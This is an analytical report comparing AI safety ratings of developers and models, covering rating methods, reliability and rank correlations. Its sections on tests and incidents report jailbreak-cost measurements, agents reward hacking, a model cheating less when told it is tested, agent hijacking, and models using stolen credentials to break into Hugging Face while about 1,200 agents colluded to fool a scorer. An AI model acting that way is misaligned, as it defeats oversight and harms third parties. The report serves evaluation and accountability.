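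Some of these changes may come from the index rather than the companies. The institute added two indicators, on serious incidents and military use, to the current harms domain. Two of the eight December reviewers left and one new reviewer joined. Small differences in score therefore mean very little. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C by losing 0.03 points. If five reviewers grade each domain, one reviewer giving a B- instead of a B in one domain lowers the overall score by 0.01, so three such decisions would cause the drop. xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point, which is much harder to explain by changes in the index or its reviewers.

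### How SaferAI scores a safety framework

For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the France-based organization SaferAI had its own staff score twelve companies, looking only at the frameworks the companies had published. They used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The criteria fall into four dimensions:

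- Risk identification is about how a company finds possible dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet, and works out how they could cause harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about how much risk the company will accept, and what measurements would show that it had reached that limit.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that they work.
- Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them, and what the company tells outsiders.

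Each criterion has a checklist. For risk tolerance, for example, the framework should state the maximum risk the company will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0 percent and an exemplary one gets 100, with 10, 25, 50, 75 and 90 in between. A firm promise such as "we will" scores higher than a vague one such as "we may consider".

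For SaferAI's ratings, one researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked that they had treated all the companies consistently. SaferAI scored twelve companies on 65 criteria, 780 scores in all, and published its reasoning for each score, with quotations from the company's framework and suggestions for improvement. A company that disagrees can therefore point to the passage it thinks SaferAI misread, which it can't do with the confidential grades from the institute's panel.

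Within each dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important. It then takes a simple average of the four dimension scores. Anthropic's overall score, for example, is (26 + 21 + 41 + 49)/4, which rounds to 34 percent.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
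| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
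| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The scores look very low, but they measure a young industry against practices that other industries took decades to develop. SaferAI therefore also calculated what a company could score by copying the best practices of its peers. It combined the highest score that any company achieved on each criterion, using the usual weights. For example, if there were two equally weighted criteria and one company scored 50 and 10 while another scored 10 and 50, each would average 30. A company that copied the better half of each framework would score 50.

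For the real frameworks, this "peer ceiling" is 54 percent, three times the median of 18 percent. The paper's summary gives 51 percent because it uses a lower ceiling for risk analysis. The gap is widest in governance, where the median is 20 percent and the ceiling is 75 percent, and most companies could improve a lot in this area without any scientific advance. For instance, only Anthropic described a role similar to an executive in charge of risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

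In other areas, companies had little to copy from one another. None scored above 10 percent for committing to look for previously unidentified kinds of risk, and all scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept.

### Policies, not practice

SaferAI grades written policies and does not check whether companies follow them. For its first ratings, in 2024, it also considered system cards and research papers. It dropped these because some companies publish far more than others and because a paper may describe something a company did only once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described an open-ended way of searching for new risks. If Anthropic's framework doesn't include this practice, SaferAI can't tell whether the company still does it.

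This choice makes the comparison fairer, but it also lets a company earn credit for a promise it later breaks. For example, xAI committed in its framework to sharing test results, but it published the Grok 4 model card late. A company with strong private safeguards and a brief policy would score too low.

SaferAI's rating also leaves out companies that have no framework, because there is no text to score. The Future of Life Institute can give such companies an F for lacking one. None of the twelve companies SaferAI rated is Chinese, and Mistral is also missing. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi, which came third.

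The ratings also go out of date when a company rewrites its policy. Anthropic's first place is based on its May 2025 policy, which included the pause commitment that the company replaced in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute notes that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the scores above are best read as a record of the earlier frameworks. The same 65 criteria date back at least to SaferAI's July 2025 ratings, which Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered. Fixed criteria make it easier to tell whether a new policy is stronger or weaker than the one it replaced.

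### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford University started in 2023, measures how much companies disclose. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point, on matters such as training data, computing power, the model's risks and how people use it after release.

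For the first edition, the researchers searched public documents. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, and many disclosed new information in the process. For the December 2025 edition, companies could again submit their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on those that did not. A company that takes part can therefore raise its score by publishing something new while the researchers are still working. This gives companies a useful incentive to disclose, but a low score may partly reflect a refusal to take part.

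The December 2025 edition covered thirteen companies. IBM came first with 95 points, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024. Excluding IBM, the average was about 35.

The earlier average of 58 and the later average of 40 are based on different sets of indicators and companies. The researchers added indicators on how companies acquire data, how people use the models and how companies monitor that use. They also added companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A company that disclosed exactly as much as before could lose points if the new indicators covered things it kept secret. The researchers did conclude that transparency had got worse, but the two averages alone can't show by how much.

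IBM's score also shows why this index can't be used as a safety rating. A company gets the same point for disclosing a worrying fact as a reassuring one, and a full account of a model's training data is of little use in judging whether the model would help someone attack a power grid.

### AI Lab Watch

AI Lab Watch, one of the earlier attempts to grade developers, was largely the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. It scored companies on what they were doing to avert catastrophic risks. Its scores were low too, at 20 percent for Google DeepMind and 5 percent for Meta, according to Stelling and colleagues. Stein-Perlman also ran a companion site, AISafetyClaims.org, on the claims companies make about the safety of their models.

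Updates to AI Lab Watch stopped on 15 September 2025, two weeks after updates to its companion site. The Future of Life Institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research as evidence on existential safety in its AI Safety Index, and has added newer research and companies that Stein-Perlman did not cover.

### What each rating measures

If a developer runs an uplift trial with novices in a laboratory and keeps the results private, the trial may make the developer's decisions much safer, but it will probably not improve any of the company's safety ratings.

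If a company's system card describes a trial of whether its model helps novices perform a task, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers can give the company credit under risk assessment in the AI Safety Index, which measures practice that the company or somebody else has documented. SaferAI rates policy text, so it would give no credit for the system card, but it could give credit for a promise in the company's framework to run such trials, even if the company had never run one. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness, so publishing the trial would raise the company's score only if it satisfied one of the hundred indicators, and the trial's result would not affect the score.

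## Ratings that test the models themselves

Company grades depend heavily on what developers publish, so a careful company that publishes little can rank below a careless one that publishes more. Other ratings avoid this problem by having an outside group run the same test on the public version of each model and compare the results. A developer gets a score even if it publishes nothing.

Shared tests were rare until recently. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) noted that evaluations of leading models had used only 12 of the 102 safety benchmarks published between 2018 and March 2024. Developers mostly reported results from a narrow set of tests they had picked themselves.

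### The cost of breaking a model's safeguards

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched a ranking of safeguards on 29 July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four models under identical conditions. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically generates a wide range of jailbreaks, then ran several hundred thousand prompts to see which ones got the models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

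FAR.AI looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as jailbreaks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area. It rates each model by how much an attacker using FAR.AI's toolkit would have to spend to find one.

| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; probably more than $14,000 |
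| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for every area tested; $24 for cyber alone |

The figure for the two strongest models is only a lower bound, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose testing one candidate jailbreak costs 50 cents. If one candidate in 100 works, finding one costs $50 on average. If none of 10,000 works, the true success rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, so the average cost is probably above about $1,700, but how far above is unknown.

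FAR.AI says Fable 5 and Sol "held", meaning it found no universal jailbreak for either. By that definition, a model could hold even if a jailbreak worked on half the requests in an area. FAR.AI also excluded some attacks from the test, and its headline prices assume a low-effort attacker. For some models, experts found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

Earlier work with FAR.AI may also have left Anthropic's and OpenAI's models better prepared for its attacks than for other people's. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), a FAR.AI newsletter, reports that FAR.AI found critical weaknesses in the safeguards of Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 and worked with both companies to reduce the risks. Cooperation doesn't fully explain the result, though, because some of the jailbreaks that worked on the weaker models used material from public forums, which Google and xAI could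 also have found. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, doubted until fairly recently that such defences could work, according to The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

FAR.AI argues that the weakest available model largely determines everyone's safety, because an attacker who fails with one model can try another. It therefore published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that every frontier model should withstand. The standard is based only on defences that some developers already use, so Google and xAI could meet it without any scientific advance. But the ranking included no open-weight models, and better safeguards on Gemini and Grok wouldn't stop someone from downloading a capable open model and removing its refusals.

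### Gray Swan's tracker

All four companies have since released newer models. Some of these appear in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a safety testing company. The tracker launched on 1 December 2026 with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Gray Swan writes its own test questions and keeps them private so they don't end up in training data.

Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets past a model's safeguards against chemical or biological misuse. Lower rates are better:

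| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Google's new model is still easier to break than OpenAI's, but these figures don't show whether the gap has narrowed since July, because FAR.AI instead measured the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak. Even when the success rate is low, repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of getting through. If each attempt independently had a 2.9 percent chance of success, there would be about an even chance that at least one of 24 attempts would work.

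Gray Swan collects new attacks through public competitions. In the latest, held in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8 percent of them. Success rates ranged from 0.3 percent against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, so the average success rate is a poor measure of what a skilled attacker could do.

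### How often agents cheat

The tracker's most widely reported results are about reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the check on a task without doing the task properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a case in which Gray Swan asked an agent to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

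Gray Swan tested 20 models on 25 scenarios like this one, repeating each variant five times. These are some of the results:

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
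| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The open models did badly as a group, and Whitehead (2026) wrote in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that they fared worst. But the two models that cheated most were closed, and the best open model cheated less than Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Google's models ranged from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, a wider spread than among the open models. A specific model's result is therefore more useful to a buyer than the maker's name or whether the weights are open.

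The exact order of the leading models means little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so its position among them is uncertain. But the gap between the leaders and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

Cheating is also hard to detect. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human reviewers and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting it. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can tell when a model takes one. This makes the count of cheating more reliable, though it can miss cheating that the designer did not anticipate.

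Models may also behave better because they recognise the test. In peralice's experiment, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when told it was being tested. If it often recognises Gray Swan's scenarios as tests, it may cheat more in ordinary work than its score suggests.

A small rate of cheating on office tasks matters for catastrophic risk mainly if it is a sign of something worse. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) gives this as the concern behind the test. Research that Anthropic published in August, as described by Faisal, offers some support, since models that learned to cheat during training later showed more serious misalignment.

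The ranking changes on tests of agent hijacking, in which outsiders try to mislead the agent. Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest, according to Faisal. Nemotron 3.5 Super VL again did poorly, with a 94.3 percent chance of failing when attackers had 15 attempts. An agent can therefore be honest when left alone but easy to hijack, or the reverse.

Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private tests to developers. OpenAI, whose models lead the cheating table, used Gray Swan as an outside tester for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also announced in August 2024 that Zico Kolter, a Gray Swan co-founder, was joining its board. None of this shows the scores are wrong, and Nvidia's model did badly even though Nvidia is helping Gray Swan build 12 more benchmarks. Still, outsiders can't rerun tests whose questions are private,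 so it would help if a group with no ties to OpenAI ran similar tests.

### Standing benchmarks

Several older or broader rankings also compare many models on the same tests, but their coverage of risks that could kill large numbers of people varies widely.

**HELM Safety**, from Stanford University, combines five benchmarks that cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Kaiyom and colleagues tested 24 models for the first version in November 2024. It was a useful step towards common standards, but a high score is almost no evidence that a model poses little risk of helping with weapons or of loss of control.

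**AIR-Bench 2024** sorts harmful requests into 314 risk categories drawn from government regulations and company policies, so it is good for checking whether a model refuses what those rules forbid. Its breadth is less useful for judging catastrophic risk, because a model can do well on hundreds of ordinary categories and badly on the few that matter most.

**The Center for AI Safety's dashboard** scores models on a risk index, where lower is better. AI Safety Newsletter's *Evaluating Frontier Models, New Gemini and Claude, Preemption is Back* reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score and called it the safest frontier model at the time. Anthropic has since replaced that model several times, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

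**F5 Labs**, part of a company that sells security products, ranks models by how well they resist attacks. Its *Adversarial Tales* (2026) gives July scores ranging from 93.08 for Claude Sonnet 5 down to 16.25 for Grok 4.3. The open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, although it came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability. Another open-weight model reached a security score that only closed models had achieved a few months earlier. Open models therefore need not have weak safeguards, at least until somebody alters the weights.

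**The Artificial Analysis Safety Index** launched on the same day as Gray Swan's tracker and covers 56 models. It combines four public evaluations with one of its own, which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests when users try common jailbreaks. The index gives more weight to refusals but also credits models for answering harmless requests on the same subjects, because a model that refused everything would score very well on most refusal tests and be useless.

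*Toward a safer future* (2026) describes an index for which Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself, without separate safety filters. This fairly represents what an attacker would face, but understates the protection on an open-weight model that a company hosts with filters. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as weapons, offensive hacking and child abuse. It leaves out deception for now, and does not measure whether an agent would escape control. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, helped develop its list of risks.

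**Concordia AI**, which assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro for its developer, also monitors Chinese and Western models for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for loss of control. It measures both what a model can do and how safely it behaves, then combines the two. This avoids overstating the danger of a model that refuses nothing but knows little, as a ranking based only on refusals would. But a weak model without safeguards can score about the same as a powerful one with good safeguards, although the powerful one would be much more dangerous if its safeguards failed.

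### Comparing the results with developers' own documents

The clearest tension is between two findings about Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind judged that the model was below its alert threshold for biological and chemical weapons, yet FAR.AI could get it to help with such requests for under $300. These findings can both be true, because Google DeepMind concluded that the model's instructions were too incomplete to help an attacker much, and a successful jailbreak doesn't show that the advice would work. But if Google DeepMind underestimated the model's ability, FAR.AI's result means that the safeguards would have offered little protection. Protection against cyberattacks is weaker still, because Google DeepMind found that the model had reached the alert threshold for them.

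Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra had low break rates and cheated the least of any model it tested. OpenAI, however, reported that its new models resisted jailbreaks less well than before and more often left out known obstacles when describing their work. These findings can both be true because OpenAI compared the models with their predecessors, while Gray Swan compared them with rivals.

Developers acknowledge that their models cheat. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that the system cards for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 both show reward hacking. Some cards also compare a developer's models with its rivals', but the developer runs those comparisons, so outside tests mainly add an independent comparison. They are most useful for assessing companies such as xAI, which gave Grok 4.1 no risk tier and so made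 no claim that a test could contradict.

### What outsiders can't test

These ratings cover models that the public can use. They can't cover unreleased models, and they provide little information about versions that a developer offers only to approved customers, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, because those customers may face fewer safeguards.

The break-in at Hugging Face shows how much a model used inside a company can differ from the same model outside it. *Your AIs don't do what you want*, a post on LessWrong, says one of the two OpenAI models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol and that OpenAI had reduced both models' refusals for a hacking test. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that the models used stolen credentials to enter part of Hugging Face's systems, which might have held the test's answers. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had exchanged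 more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the scoring program.

OpenAI confirmed its part in the incident on 21 July. Eight days later, FAR.AI announced that Sol's safeguards had held in its test. This was true of the product customers could buy, but the test could not have warned Hugging Face, because those safeguards were not fully in place during OpenAI's own work.

Tests that use single prompts also miss protections that work over time. A developer can notice that one customer keeps asking about weapons, then close the account or tell the police. FAR.AI's description of safeguards mentions refusal training, filters and monitors that read a model's reasoning, but not account bans. An attacker might need to test hundreds of jailbreaks to find one that works, and could lose the account before then. Gemini and Grok may therefore be somewhat harder to misuse than their prices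 suggest. How much harder depends on how quickly Google and xAI spot such customers and how easily a banned customer can open a new account. Outsiders could measure both if developers let them pose as attackers without warning the staff who monitor accounts.

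## How reliable the ratings are

A safety rating is unreliable if other judges, or the same judges on another day, would score the same evidence differently, and it is invalid if the score doesn't reflect safety. A rating can be reliable without being valid. For example, everyone who counted the pages in a company's system cards would get the same number, but a long card is weak evidence that the company's models are safe.

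A safety score may be valid for one purpose and nearly useless for another, because raters mean different things by safety. Artificial Analysis mainly measures refusals, while the Future of Life Institute also grades whistleblowing policies and lobbying.

### Would other reviewers give the same grades?

The usual way to measure reliability is to have several people score the same material separately and see how far they agree. The Future of Life Institute has the data to measure agreement among the reviewers of its AI Safety Index, but it keeps their individual grades confidential and publishes no such measure. Because reviewers chose their own weights, two who agreed on every fact about a company could still grade it differently.

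To illustrate how much error this could leave, suppose five reviewers grade each domain and their grades have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, about two steps on the letter scale. The typical error would then be 0.7/√5, or 0.31, in a domain score and 0.31/√6, or 0.13, in the average of six domains. A 95 percent range would extend about 0.25 points either way, which for OpenAI's score of 2.28 means 2.03 to 2.53. That score is only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+, and its December score of 2.31 was 0.01 above it, so another panel could easily place OpenAI on either side of that cutoff.

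This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, so the real error would be larger if a reviewer was harsh in every domain. But a harsh reviewer lowers every company's score, so the ranking of the companies is more reliable than their letter grades. Anthropic's lead of 0.38 over OpenAI would probably hold with a different panel, but Z.ai's lead of 0.01 over Alibaba Cloud is too small to be meaningful.

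The reviewers' published comments show one clear disagreement, over how to judge governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral with almost no evidence. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at these companies. All three received an F, but a panel that gave more weight to the absence of complaints might have given them higher grades.

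The panel also seems to have applied the military-use indicator unevenly. The institute collected evidence on it for all nine companies, but reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic, even though OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had also pursued defence work.

SaferAI's double-checking catches mistakes, but it doesn't measure agreement between independent raters either. The two researchers who checked the scores started from their colleagues' ratings, so their agreement is weak evidence that a newcomer would score the companies the same way. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "partially addressed" (25 percent) and "moderately addressed" (50 percent) is not always sharp. If all 65 criteria counted equally, moving one score across that line would change a company's total by about 0.4 points. Three such changes would be enough to close the one-point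 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks narrower questions, and its researchers discuss the results with the companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the first edition's team sent each company its scores so that it could dispute them. A company's reply is a good check on facts, because its staff know whether a document exists. Reed and colleagues used a stronger check in their study of biology reports, combining company replies with independent double scoring.

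Outsiders could test the AI Safety Index in a similar way. The institute publishes the evidence it gave its reviewers, so somebody could recruit a second panel, have it grade the same material and compare the results.

### Changes between editions

A reliable rating should also stay fairly steady when a company's behaviour does. Anthropic's last three scores in the AI Safety Index are 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66. DeepSeek's scores varied much more, from 0.37 (an F) in July 2025 to 1.02 (a D) in December 2025 and 0.47 (an F) in July 2026. Z.ai went from 0.62 to 1.12 and then to 0.88.

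DeepSeek gave reviewers a reason to lower its risk assessment grade by launching V4 without publishing any results on dangerous capabilities. But its governance grade also fell from D to F, and its information-sharing grade fell from C- to D-. It's hard to name anything DeepSeek did in a year that would explain both a large rise and a large fall. Part of the swing probably comes from changes in the indicators, the panel and how reviewers interpreted missing evidence. Ratings are probably least stable for the companies that publish least.

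### Mistakes in the July report

The Future of Life Institute's July report contains several inconsistencies:

- OpenAI's overall grade is a C in one place and a C+ in another, though the score is the same in both.
- It states that no company "exceeds C-" on existential safety, when the best grade was a D+. The sentence is literally true, but a reader would assume that somebody had earned a C-.
- It refers to eight companies and then names nine. The web version has the right number.
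- The web version also gives a grading scale with whole letters only, which doesn't allow for grades such as C+.
- The definition of the governance domain mostly describes how openly companies share information, which is the subject of a different domain. If reviewers worked from that definition, they may have counted openness twice.

The first four are editing errors and probably changed no scores. But they are a reason to publish the individual grades, because nobody outside the institute could spot a similar error in the averages. The institute's failure to count METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports is more serious, because it may have lowered Anthropic's score.

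### Do the ratings agree with one another?

If several ratings measure something real, they should rank companies in a similar order. The table ranks only the five companies that appear in all three ratings compared here, from 1 (best) to 5.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI | Transparency index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Google (DeepMind) | 3 | 4 | 2 |
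| Meta | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a company's two ranks, and n is the number of companies. Between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI, the differences are 0, 0, −1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, and n(n² − 1) is 5 × 24, or 120. So ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

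The rankings in the AI Safety Index and the transparency index differ by one swap of adjacent places, so ρ is again 0.9. For SaferAI and the transparency index, the squared rank differences add up to 6, so ρ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7.

The small number of companies makes these figures weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Five companies can be ranked in only 120 ways, and five of those rankings have a ρ of at least 0.9 with any given ranking. Two random rankings would agree this well about 4 percent of the time, and would reach 0.7 about 12 percent of the time. Small changes in score also have large effects. SaferAI puts Meta one point above Google DeepMind, and if those two swapped places, its ranking would match the AI Safety Index's exactly.

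Another problem is that the formula is exact only when there are no ties. These five companies all have different numerical scores, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind both have a published letter grade of C.

SaferAI also scored policies from 2025, so the AI Safety Index's December edition is closer in date than the July one. xAI ranked above Meta in the December edition. Using that edition instead of July's lowers the index's correlation with SaferAI from 0.9 to 0.7 and its correlation with the transparency index from 0.9 to 0.8.

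The institute also drew on SaferAI's evidence, so their rankings should agree to some extent. The transparency index is a more independent check, and it shares eight companies with the AI Safety Index. For those eight, the squared differences in rank add up to 18, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 108/504, or about 0.79. Half of that total comes from DeepSeek, which ranks fourth of the eight for transparency and seventh for safety, probably because it has published more about how it builds its models than about what harm they could do.

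All three ratings broadly place Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind above xAI, but they don't establish the order of companies with similar scores. Their agreement doesn't prove that they are valid, because all three rely on public documents and could miss the same things.

### Do higher grades mean better protection?

One problem is that companies can improve their scores by improving their paperwork. In the transparency index, all three companies in the top group had written their own reports for the researchers, and none of the bottom three had. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' effort considerably affects their scores. But effort doesn't explain all the differences, because Anthropic ranked above Google and OpenAI without submitting a report.

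SaferAI's ratings of companies' promises have a similar problem. Stelling and colleagues check whether a framework describes a process, but not whether the process is any good. A company can score well for defining a capability threshold even if it sets the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. Stelling and colleagues also warn that public ratings may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation.

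xAI shows how far a policy can drift from conduct. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, which the company released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack, and the final framework, published that August, no longer included them. Someone who reads only the final text can't see that the company has already passed a limit it once proposed.

Some important protections are almost invisible from outside. The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Weak protection could undo much of a company's other safety work, since a thief could run the model without its safeguards. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that security reviews had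 put the two top-ranked companies at or just below level three on a five-level scale. This account is second-hand, but it describes a serious danger that the index largely misses.

Ratings also go out of date quickly. The institute graded OpenAI on GPT-5.5 in July 2026. Two days after Axios covered the results, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that release along with new models from xAI and Meta. The evidence on xAI was already old. The institute's section on dangerous capability tests used the Grok 4.1 card from November 2025, although xAI had published a card for Grok 4.20 in April 2026, two months before the deadline for evidence.

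The transparency index also scored outdated models. Its December 2025 edition covered OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), though both companies had released successors that summer. Rating an old model is less of a problem for judging a company's habits than for judging its current product. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) sensibly advises business customers to treat the AI Safety Index as a guide to how a supplier governs itself, and to ask for current test results before adopting a model.

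Averaging can also hide a failure in one area behind good marks in others. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's first place with reports linking its technology to an attack on a school in Iran that killed around 120 girls. Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know how the military had used the system. If the reports are right, no amount of transparency makes up for harm on that scale.

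For catastrophic risks, including existential ones, a company's lowest domain grade would be a better summary than its average, because a company that publishes everything but can't control its most capable models is still extremely dangerous. If the institute used the lowest grade, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D and everyone else an F.

Tests of the models themselves partly support the company grades. The cost of breaking each model's safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* fits the order of the four companies in the AI Safety Index. But the institute gave Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment as the two leaders, even though its model was at least 45 times cheaper to break than theirs. A company can assess a risk well without protecting against it well, and the index measures assessment better than protection.

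### Did the ratings give any warning of the 2026 incidents?

The grades did not predict the most serious incidents. OpenAI led the institute's ranking for risk assessment two weeks before it confirmed that its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic ranked first overall when its models attacked real targets during tests.

The written criticism was more useful than the ratings. In the same July report, the institute urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before deploying models widely within the company rather than afterwards, and noted that the period before external testing was largely unassessed. Stelling and colleagues had found that safeguards against loss of control were underdeveloped across the industry. Both groups identified the right kind of weakness, but neither predicted which company would have an incident or how it would happen.

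xAI is probably the best evidence that the institute's ratings can predict later problems, though a single case could easily be luck. In December 2025 xAI was the only company to fail on current harms, and by July reviewers were criticising it over sexual images of minors that people had made with Grok.

The summer's incidents don't show that the low-ranked companies are safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the most capable models, which can do more damage when something goes wrong. They also allow more outside testing and disclosed many of the incidents themselves. A fair test of the ratings would compare companies with equally capable models and equally visible mistakes, but there are too few frontier developers for that.

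### Chinese and open-weight developers

Chinese companies are difficult to rate fairly because they report much of their testing to regulators instead of the public. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't tell whether the voluntary promises common in America or the draft rules common in China are the better guide to how companies behave.

Some of the index's indicators still suit Western companies better. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company reports to a G7 process and whether it signed the European Union's code of practice, and China belongs to neither the G7 nor the EU. If reviewers weighted indicators equally, the two would add at most about 0.14 points to a company's overall score. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud trail Meta by more than 0.4 points, and Meta didn't sign the code either, so these indicators explain little of the gap.

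The lack of evidence is a bigger problem. The institute's recommendations to Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are nearly identical, although the three companies behave quite differently. DeepSeek's F for risk assessment is a fair grade for disclosure, but outsiders can't tell how well it reflects the company's testing, which reportedly included an unpublished evaluation in 2025.

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-source work. It argued that businesses using open weights can build the safety controls they need, and that a few companies shouldn't decide in private what is safe for everyone. The complaint has some merit, since indicators such as watermarking and protection against harmful fine-tuning favour companies that keep control of their models.

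But a company that publishes a model's weights can still test it for dangerous abilities before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Z.ai also publishes weights and ranked four places higher than Mistral. The transparency index is further evidence against Mistral, whose score fell by 37 points in a year to one of the lowest, even though open developers tend to do better there than closed ones. However, the researchers scored Mistral Medium 3, which they did not count as an open model.

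### The raters' own positions

The Future of Life Institute campaigns on the subject it grades. One of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. If the indicators were weighted equally, each would be worth up to 0.07 points. Answering the survey could therefore fully explain why Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud, but it can't explain the large gaps between companies.

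Several reviewers also have strong public views. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, calls the companies' lack of credible safety plans "scandalous" on the index's web page. Sneha Revanur leads a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and the panel grades companies' lobbying on such regulation, among other things. Nobody outside the institute can check whether she graded the lobbying or gave lower marks to companies that oppose her group's policies.

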